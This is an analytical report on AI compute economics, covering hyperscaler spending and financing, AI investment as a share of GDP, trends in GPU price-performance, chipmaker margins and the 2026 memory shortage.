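Companies can cover the gap by cutting share buybacks, selling shares or borrowing. The five cut their buybacks from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same period of 2026, which freed $68 billion but leaves little more to cut. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion in June by selling shares and securities that convert into shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Amazon took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017 in October. AI-related dollar bond sales had reached about $419 billion for the year by mid-October, 90% more than in all of 2025, according to CryptoPotato.

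If Epoch AI's two trends continued, these sources would have to grow very quickly. The five companies' third-quarter deficit is about $125 billion at an annual rate. With capital expenditure growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, the annual deficit would reach about $585 billion by the third quarter of 2027 and $1.5 trillion by the third quarter of 2028. If capital expenditure grew only 37% a year, the deficits would be about $280 billion and $520 billion, closer to what the bond market supplied in 2026.

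Shareholders have already shown some concern. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% after its October results, while Microsoft's rose after it reported better free cash flow than analysts expected. Cai and Sriram (2026) report in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* that one investor told Reuters a $300 billion spending plan from Alphabet for 2027 could scare the market. That plan would increase Alphabet's spending by about 50%, well below the 70% trend.

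A sudden stop is unlikely, partly because the companies have promised to keep buying. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that haven't started and other obligations. S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow at six large companies, including SpaceX, to stay negative in 2027 and recover by 2029, according to 王. The recovery could come from higher income or slower spending.

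### AI investment as a share of GDP

Even with willing lenders, investment can't grow much faster than the economy forever. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates that AI investment will equal 0.9% of world GDP in 2026, and that the $581 billion invested in the US will equal 1.8% of US GDP. Epoch AI's narrower measure, spending on computing infrastructure, was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter, double its earlier share. Goldman Sachs says investment in past general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP.

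If investment has a share *s*₀ of GDP today, the number of years until it reaches a share *s*₁ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(s_1/s_0)}{\ln(g/n)}$$

Here *g* is the yearly growth factor of investment and *n* is that of GDP. The table starts from Goldman Sachs's shares for 2026 and uses GDP growth of 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The investment growth rates are close to Fitzgerald's estimate for 2027, Epoch AI's trend since 2023 and the doubling in the first nine months of 2026.

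| Level | 40% growth a year | 70% growth a year | 100% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of US GDP, for investment in the US | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 2% of world GDP | 2.8 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 5% of world GDP | 6.0 years | 3.6 years | 2.7 years |

If AI investment kept growing at 70% a year, it would pass the top of the historical range in the US in 2028 and reach the same share of GDP worldwide by about 2030. Spending doesn't have to stop at 5% of GDP, and GDP would grow faster if AI made the economy much more productive. But if the recent growth rate lasted through 2030, AI investment would exceed all the buildouts that Goldman Sachs uses for comparison.

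Goldman Sachs's own projection shows investment growth slowing much earlier. It puts AI investment at 1.3% of world GDP in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028. If GDP grows 5% a year, investment grows about 50% in 2027 and only 13% in 2028. If price-performance keeps improving 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, the computing added each year would grow 2.0- to 2.3-fold in 2027 and 1.5- to 1.7-fold in 2028. Goldman Sachs thinks the usual forecasts for 2027 are probably too low, so the slowdown may come later.

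The Information argues that capital is already the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030 and says the investment required could approach $7 trillion. However, if AI investment starts at $1 trillion in 2026, it needs to grow only 17% a year to total $7 trillion by the end of 2030, so that much could be raised even if growth slowed sharply.

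### Lending against future revenue

Epoch AI has since published evidence against the idea that investors wait for returns, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in US computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, much of which investors arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

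A company set up for the deal borrows about $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid after the others. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with Google supporting the rent payments.

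Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth. This seems right for the next year or two. The lenders release the equipment money in about 16 stages, but each release depends on the delivery of new racks, not on what earlier racks have earned.

The guarantees may be harder to extend. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would take roughly $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom or a similar company would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to keep the same level of protection. Google, the other guarantor, is borrowing to pay for its own data centres. A fall in demand for AI would hurt the borrowers and their guarantors at the same time.

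### AI revenue and the value of older chips

Revenue gives lenders a better reason to keep lending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026, and says OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Later reports give higher figures but rely on unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion.

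Company statements also need careful reading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could grow 80-fold in 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Parekh's *AI*. Growth on that scale from $9 billion would bring it to $720 billion, about as much as the four largest buyers plan to invest that year. His remark is better read as a description of one very fast period.

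The cloud companies' revenue figures are more reliable because they come from published results. Amazon (2026) reported that revenue at its cloud business, AWS, rose 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter, and it projects growth of over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft's Azure grew 48% and Google Cloud 103%. Some of this revenue has little to do with AI, and some is money that AI developers have raised from investors and spent on computing. Google Cloud has $561 billion of unfilled orders and expects to turn more than 55% of them into revenue within two years.

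Even on the highest figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year, while the world is investing about $1 trillion. They don't have to cover all of that, since other companies use most of the world's AI computing power. The investment also earns money for several years. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. If the whole industry has the same mix, $1 trillion of investment leads to about $108 billion a year in depreciation, not counting buildings. If the equipment is worth using for only three years, depreciation doubles to $217 billion a year.

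So far, older chips have held their value. Goldman Sachs found GPU rental prices, among other indicators, near the top of their range since 2022. Patel says H100s become more valuable as software improves, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an unsigned summary of his interview. But computing has been scarce throughout this period. If supply caught up with demand, older chips would have to compete with newer ones that do the same work with less electricity.

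Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated spending. Analysts' average forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). The four largest buyers raised their own plans from about $640 billion to over $720 billion over the same period. The increases first paused in October, when Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and Microsoft cut its plan by the same amount because of the late deliveries.

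## Whether a dollar still buys twice the computing every two years

If AI spending slows, growth in computing power will depend more on how much computing each dollar buys. Doubling every two years means improving by 41% a year. Most measures of GPU price-performance since 2006 give doubling times between 1.7 and 2.5 years, so the two-year doubling still roughly holds. But the measures differ in which chips, prices and kinds of arithmetic they use. Memory has also improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed.

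### GPU prices from 2006 to 2021

For the years before the AI boom, the main source is Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. It found that computing per dollar, measured on 32-bit numbers, grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). Earlier GPU estimates of the doubling time ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

Price-performance doubled faster, every 2.07 years, among the 26 GPU models that researchers used for well-known machine-learning systems. Epoch AI warned against treating this as a separate, faster trend for AI hardware. As research groups got more money, they moved from average GPUs to the best ones, which would make the trend steeper even if GPUs improved no faster. The interval was also wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, because the sample was so small. Epoch AI concluded that a doubling time of two years was too optimistic and that 2.5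 years was about right.

The study counts each model once, regardless of how many were sold, and includes gaming cards. It describes what was on the market, which can differ a lot from what AI companies buy.

### The average AI chip sold since 2023

The quarterly price-performance figures given earlier for 2023 to 2025 come from a newer Epoch AI series, which gives more weight to the chips that sell most. Its formula for each quarter is

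$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i \text{TPP}_i \times n_i}{\sum_i p_i \times n_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of chips of type *i* sold in the quarter and *p* is the price per chip. The result grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Without the adjustment for inflation, it grew 45% a year.

Nearly all of the improvement came after mid-2024, when price-performance roughly doubled each year during the one-off switch to Blackwell chips. These three years are too short to establish a long-run rate. Over a longer period, the annual rate depends on which chip is the starting point. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which also works out to 49% a year. But in its table, the GB300 gives only about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 from 2020, or 29% a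 year.

The trend also depends on the choice of TPP as the measure of computing. A GB300 counts as 3.8 H100s by TPP but only 2.5 by 8-bit speed. Repeating Epoch AI's fit with the lower value reduces the trend from 49% to 40% a year, a doubling every 2.1 years. For developers who can't use 4-bit arithmetic, price-performance has therefore improved at almost exactly the historical rate.

Changes in export policy also affect the average. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet US limits on sales to China, and it gives about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. It made up 10% of chip spending in the last quarter of 2024 and none a year later. Excluding it from both quarters cuts the improvement in 2025 from 1.81-fold to 1.66-fold.

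Another limit is that, apart from the H100, each chip keeps one price throughout, so later discounts don't appear.

### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits one trend to 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025, and another to the fastest GPU of each year.

| Measure | Growth a year, all GPUs | Doubling time, all GPUs | Growth a year, fastest GPU of each year |
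|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 years | 69% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.7 years | 58% |
| 64-bit speed (GPUs with many 64-bit units) | 40% | 2.1 years | 41% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 30% |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years | 23% |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years | 9% |

Because prices rose, computing per dollar grew more slowly than computing per chip. It increased 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every 2.0 years, and 31% a year for 32-bit, doubling every 2.5 years. These rates aren't adjusted for inflation, so the real improvement was slightly faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues left a third of the GPUs out of this calculation because they couldn't find a price. Nvidia usually doesn't publish prices for its best data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own.

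Speed per watt improved faster than speed per dollar. For the fastest GPU of each year, 16-bit speed per watt grew 55% a year, doubling every 1.6 years. Speed per dollar for the same GPUs grew only 37% a year, calculated by dividing growth in speed by growth in price.

Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast their results with two earlier Epoch AI studies, which found that 16-bit speed grew only 36% a year. Those studies covered 170 devices, including many that AI companies rarely use. They also analysed tensor cores, which multiply small tables of numbers in one step, separately from a GPU's ordinary processing units. Nvidia introduced the first tensor core in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat the switch to tensor cores as part of the same trend, because chip space used for one kind of unit can't be used for the other. The results differ less when measured per dollar. Epoch AI found growth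 of 30% a year for both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 41% for 16-bit and 31% for 32-bit.

Counting the gains from tensor cores makes sense for a history of what buyers could get, but is less useful for prediction. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit hardware and then tensor cores raised speed roughly tenfold. The fastest GPU's 16-bit speed rose about 6,400-fold over 18 years, or 63% a year. Without that one tenfold gain, it would have risen 43% a year.

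GPU performance has grown more slowly since the H100. Nvidia's B300, the fastest GPU in the study, performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 990 trillion for the H100 three years earlier. That is growth of 31% a year, half the long-run rate. The B300 also uses 1,100 watts, up from the H100's 700, so 16-bit speed per watt improved only 13% a year. Measured by TPP, which includes the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic, performance grew 52% a year per chip and 31% a year per watt.

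Rubin may bring growth back up. Patel puts its 16-bit speed at about 5,000 trillion operations a second. If that figure is comparable with the others, growth in speed since the H100 would average 50% a year through 2026.

### Work that waits for memory

Peak speed assumes that a chip always has numbers ready to multiply. In practice, it has to fetch many of them from memory. A simple model of the speed it can actually reach is

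$$\text{speed} = \min(F,\ I \times B)$$

where *F* is the peak speed, *B* is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and *I* is the number of operations the program performs on each byte it fetches. If *I* is small, a higher peak speed makes no difference.

Generating text with a language model is a common example. To produce each token, or piece of a word, the chip reads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so *I* is about 1 for a single user. A B300 reads about 7.7 trillion bytes a second, so it would perform about 7.7 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak.

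Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With 100 users, *I* rises to about 100 operations per byte, but the B300 needs about 290 to reach its peak speed. Nvidia's fastest GPU in 2007 needed fewer than five. The chip must also read each user's stored conversation data separately, which takes up more of the bandwidth as conversations get longer.

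The difference between memory and arithmetic is even larger per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year, doubling every nine years, and memory size per dollar grew 9% a year. After ten years at these rates, a dollar buys 31 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but only about twice as much bandwidth. High-bandwidth memory has improved faster than the older kind that Nvidia also uses, but its high price cancels most of that advantage.

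These figures probably understate progress in running models. Developers have redesigned their models to read less data and store weights in fewer bits, so chips can do more with each byte they read. Faster links between chips also help. They are partly why Blackwell outperformed the H100's generation twentyfold in Patel's comparison, even though its peak speed is only two to three times as high. Blackwell's lead may well be smaller when users can wait longer for their text.

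### Where the gains came from

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that AI computing improved a thousandfold in eight years, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace the claim to a comparison of two Nvidia chips, the P100, which performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second.

Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications by zero. It works only if at least two of every four numbers are zero, a condition many programs can't meet. The B200's two processor dies account for another factor of two. The remaining gain of about 66-fold comes from tensor cores, smaller transistors, larger dies and other design improvements.

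Lower precision helps developers who can use it, but precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. Each halving roughly doubles speed, which equals about two years of progress at the historical rate.

TPP removes most, but not all, of this effect. On the B300, 4-bit arithmetic is 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit, so its TPP is more than 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8. Nvidia made room for AI arithmetic partly by removing 64-bit units, which scientific programs such as climate models often need. AMD's best GPU in 2025 was about 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic.

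Smaller transistors contributed little to the jump in price-performance after mid-2024, because Blackwell uses essentially the same manufacturing process as the H100's generation. Nvidia got much of the extra speed by putting two large dies in one package. Each die is about 800 square millimetres, close to the 858 that a lithography machine can print at once, so further growth has to come from adding more dies.

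Adding dies makes a chip faster, but it improves price-performance only if the price rises more slowly than the speed. This has worked so far because dies cost little to make. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer for the B200 costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies work. With 60 dies on a wafer, each working die costs about $470, while a B200 sells for around $37,000. Nvidia can therefore double the silicon in a chip without coming close to doubling the price.

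Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth can continue at past rates, because lower precision and multi-die chips may soon bring smaller gains. Rubin also uses a newer manufacturing process, so the slowdown they expect may not come with the next generation.

### Nvidia's margin and Google's costs

The price of a chip includes the seller's profit. If *m* is the gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, then

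$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\text{performance}}{\text{production cost}} \times (1 - m)$$

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the margin on a B200 at about 80%. Nvidia's actual margin on Blackwell is probably lower, because it sells most of these chips inside larger systems that are likely to be less profitable. SemiAnalysis put the H100's margin above 85%. At an 85% margin, a B200 would have sold for nearly $43,000 instead of $37,000. The lower margin gave buyers about 15% more computing per dollar, a small part of the gain from the H100 to Blackwell.

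Google's chips look much cheaper than Nvidia's because the prices being compared include different profit margins. In the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI rated the GB300 at 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 and Google's TPU v6e at 5.88 times. The GB300 figure uses the market price, which includes Nvidia's profit, while the TPU figure uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which includes their smaller profit but not Google's.

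If Google sold the v6e with a 60% margin, outside buyers would get the same performance per dollar as from a GB300. If Nvidia supplied the GB300 at production cost, and its margin on that chip is about 80%, as on the B200, the GB300's performance per dollar would rise to nearly 12, twice what Google gets from the v6e. These figures therefore show that Google saves a lot by not paying Nvidia's margin, not that its chip is cheaper to make for the same performance.

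Epoch AI's average for computing per dollar mixes the two kinds of price. If Google and Amazon buy a larger share of the world's chips, the average will rise even if no chip gets better. If Google sells more TPUs to other companies, Epoch will probably record those sales at higher prices, which would lower the average.

Competition could extend the trend by reducing margins. If Nvidia's margin fell from 80% to 50%, buyers would get 2.5 times as much computing per dollar, equal to about two and a half years of progress at the historical rate. The gain could happen only once, but it might come when technical progress is slowing.

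AMD has caught up on some specifications. In 2017, Nvidia's best GPU was about five times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit arithmetic, but by 2025 AMD's was 12% faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues still don't expect a major shift in the market, partly because Nvidia's software is better and more widely used.

A shortage of production capacity also protects Nvidia's margins. AMD and Google need the same TSMC production lines and the same kind of memory, so they can't take many of Nvidia's customers until they can get more of both. Those margins are more likely to fall once supply catches up with demand.

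### More expensive wafers and memory

A new manufacturing process makes transistors cheaper only if the number of working transistors on a wafer rises faster than the wafer's price. Dean expected the move to TSMC's 3 nm process to improve performance by a factor of 1.7. On that estimate, a 3 nm wafer could cost up to about $29,000 before the silicon for the same performance became more expensive. Low yields would lower that limit, because each working die would cost 50% more if 40% of dies worked instead of 60%.

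Patel said in March 2026 that TSMC was not raising prices. But new processes, including TSMC's 2 nm, are more expensive to run. Lithography now makes up about 30% of the cost of an advanced wafer, up from 17% around 2014.

Even a large rise in wafer prices would have little direct effect on Nvidia's customers. The two dies in a B200 together cost about $940. If the wafer price doubled and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the chip's price would rise by less than 3%. The end of cheaper transistors would do more harm by limiting chip design, because Nvidia would have fewer extra transistors to work with in each generation.

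Memory is a bigger risk. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips grew from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The share spent on processor dies stayed at 13% to 14%. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for $20 billion of the increase.

A B200 contains about $2,900 of memory. The next table shows how the B200's price would change if memory prices doubled. The change depends on how Nvidia sets its prices.

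| Nvidia's response to doubled memory prices | New price | Increase | Loss of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds only the extra cost | $39,900 | 8% | 7% |
| Keeps the same percentage margin | $53,800 | 45% | 31% |

A 45% increase would cancel out about a year of progress. Google would have less room to absorb higher memory prices, because the price it pays is closer to the production cost. Patel expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again.

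Failed packages add to the cost. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of B200 packages pass their tests. When one fails, Nvidia loses the dies and memory inside it. Larger packages with more dies and memory would make each failure more expensive.

### What renters pay

Many AI developers rent their chips, and rental prices have moved in the opposite direction from computing per dollar at purchase. Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner $1.40 an hour over five years, including the server and data centre. It might have rented for $2 an hour in 2024. He reasons that if companies could buy as many new chips as they wanted, competition from Blackwell would cut the H100's rent to about $1 an hour in 2026, and Rubin would cut it to $0.70 in 2027.

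Some AI developers signed two- to three-year contracts to rent H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. A developer paying that rate in 2026 gets 17% less H100 time per dollar than one who paid $2 in 2024, although new chips have become much better value.

With new chips in short supply, the rent for an H100 depends on how much a developer can earn from it, and better models and software have raised that amount. Patel's highest price isn't an average, but Epoch AI also reported a general rise in GPU rents in its May report.

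Current rental prices are also a poor guide to what most users pay. Patel says that over 98% of computing at CoreWeave, a cloud company, is on contracts longer than three years, so current prices apply mainly to new capacity and capacity whose contracts have expired. Rental prices still indicate scarcity. If they fell sharply while new chips kept improving, supply would probably be catching up with demand, and chipmakers' margins might fall next.

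### Energy efficiency

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. If an H100 uses 1,700 watts, including its server and cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, power costs about 14 cents an hour, a tenth of the total hourly cost of $1.40.

Electricity would matter more if chips stopped becoming more efficient. Suppose all other costs per unit of computing kept halving every two years but the electricity needed per unit stayed the same. After six years, electricity would be nearly half the total cost, and computing would cost 70% more than if electricity use per unit had also halved every two years.

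Chips are still far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. A B300 uses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation. Even if every operation erased 10,000 bits, the chip would use over 10,000 times the minimum.

Practical limits will come much sooner. The leakage that ended Dennard scaling still limits how far engineers can lower a chip's voltage. Moving data around a chip also takes energy, even with smaller transistors. The 13% yearly improvement in 16-bit speed per watt from the H100 to the B300 suggests that gains are already harder to get without smaller transistors or lower precision.

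### Which measure to use

The right measure depends on what the forecaster already knows.

| Starting point of the forecast | Measure to use | Recent growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | Performance per dollar of all chips sold | 40% to 49%, 2023 to 2025 |
| Number of Nvidia's best chips | Performance per chip | 31% to 52%, H100 to B300 |
| Power available for those chips | Performance per watt | 13% to 31%, H100 to B300 |

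The lower rate in each row excludes the gain from 4-bit arithmetic on the newest chips, and the higher rate includes it. A forecast that measures computing in H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed should use the lower rate for spending, because the higher one would switch from 8-bit to 4-bit speed partway through. If the spending forecast includes future inflation, the 49% rate should be 45%.

For a forecast to 2030, about 40% a year seems a better central assumption for growth in computing per dollar than 49%. It matches both the historical doubling every two years and the long-run 16-bit trend for Nvidia's GPUs, and it doesn't depend on another gain from lower precision. Rubin could raise the rate for a year or two, and more expensive memory could lower it. Over five years, 40% a year gives 5.4 times as much computing per dollar, compared with 7.3 times at 49% and 4.2 times at the 33% that Epoch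 AI found for 2006 to 2021.

None of these rates is enough to forecast how well the world's chips will run a particular kind of model. For that, tests of real models on complete systems are best, and memory bandwidth is a useful check for work that involves long conversations. An analyst comparing how efficiently Google and Nvidia make chips should use production costs for both.

Forecasts based on total capital expenditure need one more adjustment, because only part of the money buys chips. The cost of buildings, cooling and power equipment depends mostly on how much power the chips use, so computing per dollar spent on them follows performance per watt. Suppose chips are 60% of the cost and improve by 40% a year per dollar, while the computing that each dollar of buildings and equipment supports grows by 20%. The cost of a unit of computing then falls to

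$$\frac{0.6}{1.4} + \frac{0.4}{1.2} = 0.76$$

of its previous level, so each dollar of total investment buys about 31% more computing, a doubling every two and a half years.

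## Whether memory supply will hold back accelerators

Memory makes up about half the cost of building an accelerator, and in 2026 it became scarce and very expensive. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron took in 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter, according to figures in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Most of their new factories won't produce much before 2028, so until then AI companies can get more memory mainly by outbidding phone and PC makers.

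### Why accelerators use HBM

A processor exchanges data with its memory through connections along its edges, and the space for these is limited because the largest die a lithography machine can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres. Patel explains that designers often give two of the four sides to memory and the other two to links with other chips. They use HBM because it moves far more data through each millimetre of edge than ordinary DRAM.

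Rubin uses the HBM4 generation. One HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of edge and has 2,048 data connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second. With eight bits to a byte, its bandwidth is

$$\frac{2{,}048 \times 10 \times 10^9}{8} \approx 2.5 \text{ trillion bytes (2.5 terabytes) a second}$$

DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in servers and PCs, fits only 64 to 128 connections along the same edge. Each connection carries about 8 billion bits a second, for a total of 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes a second. HBM4 carries 20 to 40 times as much.

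Two or three HBM4 stacks fit along a 33-millimetre side of a die, so a die with stacks on two sides could read 10 to 15 terabytes a second, compared with less than 1 from DDR5. Memory bandwidth already limits how fast a chip can generate text for a single user, so the same die would generate text at least 20 times more slowly with DDR5.

### What HBM takes from phones and PCs

A bit of HBM uses three to four times the wafer area of a bit of ordinary DRAM. Thousands of vertical connections run through each chip in a stack, taking up space that could hold memory cells. The circuits for the wide connection to the processor take up more space. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of being sound, only 78% of 12-layer stacks work. DonanımHaber's *Samsung'dan da kötü haber* (2026) reports that the next generations of HBM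 will put further pressure on total memory capacity.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which takes as much wafer area as 240 to 320 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. That much DRAM would be enough for 20 to 27 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each.

In March 2026, Patel expected smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027, mostly because cheap phones would become too expensive to make. If the 300 million phones lost in 2026 would have had 6 gigabytes of memory each, not making them would free enough wafer area for the HBM in 6 to 7 million H100s. Companies bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026, so the freed area would supply HBM for only about a third of a year's purchases.

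The research firm Gartner expected a much smaller drop. In February it forecast that smartphone shipments would fall 8.4% and PC shipments 10.4%, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). On the same assumptions, the forecast fall in phone shipments would free enough memory for only about 2 million H100s.

Higher memory prices have already hurt device makers. Patel estimated that the cost of the DRAM in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to $150. Samsung makes both memory and phones. In the third quarter of 2026, its chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won ($80 billion), while its phone and network businesses lost 0.6 trillion won because of rising costs, according to *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (Mathur, 2026).

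### How the shortage developed

An earlier glut led to the memory shortage. Knight recalls in *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* that memory prices collapsed in early 2023 and Micron cut its workforce by 15%. Patel says memory makers lost money that year and built no new factories for three to four years.

Demand then rose faster than memory makers had planned for. A language model keeps working data, called the KV cache, for every token in a conversation, so a conversation twice as long needs twice as much memory for the cache. Models that reason at length before answering, and agents that work for hours, made conversations much longer. Patel says this was foreseeable in 2024, but prices took about a year to respond and memory makers took another three to six months to start building.

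AI companies also needed more ordinary DRAM. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports that cloud companies were expanding their general-purpose servers as well as their AI servers. The table shows the quarterly rise in contract prices, which memory makers negotiate with large customers. Most of the figures come from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. The second- and third-quarter figures for 2026 come from IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), and the 2027 forecasts come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

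| Quarter | Change in DRAM prices from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45% to 50% |
| Q1 2026 (forecast in February) | +90% to 95% |
| Q2 2026 | about +80% |
| Q3 2026 | about +40% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10% to 15% |
| Q1 2027 (forecast) | +5% to 10% |
| Q2 2027 (forecast) | +3% to 8% |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 (forecast) | 0% to +5% each |

Together, these figures imply that prices rose about sevenfold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But the industry's revenue rose only 4.7-fold, from $41.4 billion to $192.6 billion, so the average price can't have risen sevenfold unless shipments fell. Older contracts and slower price increases for HBM probably explain much of the difference.

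TrendForce's forecasts were far too low while memory prices were rising. It first forecast that prices would rise 8–13% in the last quarter of 2025. In October it raised the forecast to 18–23%, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025), but prices rose at least twice that much. Its forecasts for 2027 could be just as far off, in either direction.

Expensive DDR5 also makes HBM harder to get, because the two compete for the same production lines. In mid-2025, HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, cost over four times as much per bit as DDR5. Since it used three to four times the area per bit, a wafer of HBM earned at least as much as a wafer of DDR5. If DDR5 prices tripled and HBM prices stayed the same, a wafer of HBM would earn less than half as much as a wafer of DDR5. Memory makers would have good reason to switch production to DDR5 unless accelerator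 companies paid more for HBM.

### New factories and long-term contracts

Memory makers can install more machines only where they have clean rooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips. Patel considers clean rooms the main limit in 2026 and 2027, and expects EUV machines to become more important later. The next table lists the main expansion plans.

| Company | Facility | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
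| SK Hynix | M15X | full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, first phase | full operation in 2027 |
| SK Hynix | Cheongju, HBM packaging and testing | complete by the end of 2027 |
| Micron | first new Idaho factory | first wafers in the second half of 2027 |
| Samsung | P5, Pyeongtaek | by 2028 |
| Micron | Hiroshima, HBM | first output in 2028 |
| Micron | further clean rooms | late 2028 onwards |

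Micron gave the Idaho date in September 2025. It has since increased its budget, but Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) reports that most of the extra money will go into construction, largely for clean rooms that open in late 2028 or later.

Memory makers could afford to build more. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026 and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders. Its revenue in the third quarter alone was 104.6 trillion won. But after the losses of 2023, it has reason to worry about building too much.

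Long-term contracts reduce that risk. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers, most lasting five years, with prices that follow the market within an agreed range. These agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Samsung has 10 such customers and wants these agreements to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity by 2030. The contracts may not hold in a downturn, though. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* (2026) points out that if prices fell far enough, customers might do better to pay a penalty and leave.

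### How long the shortage could last

SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, because advanced memory is difficult to make and factories take years to build. A year earlier it expected HBM to stay tight only through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). Samsung expects the gap to widen in 2027 and the market to remain tight through 2028. Micron also expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, as Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports.

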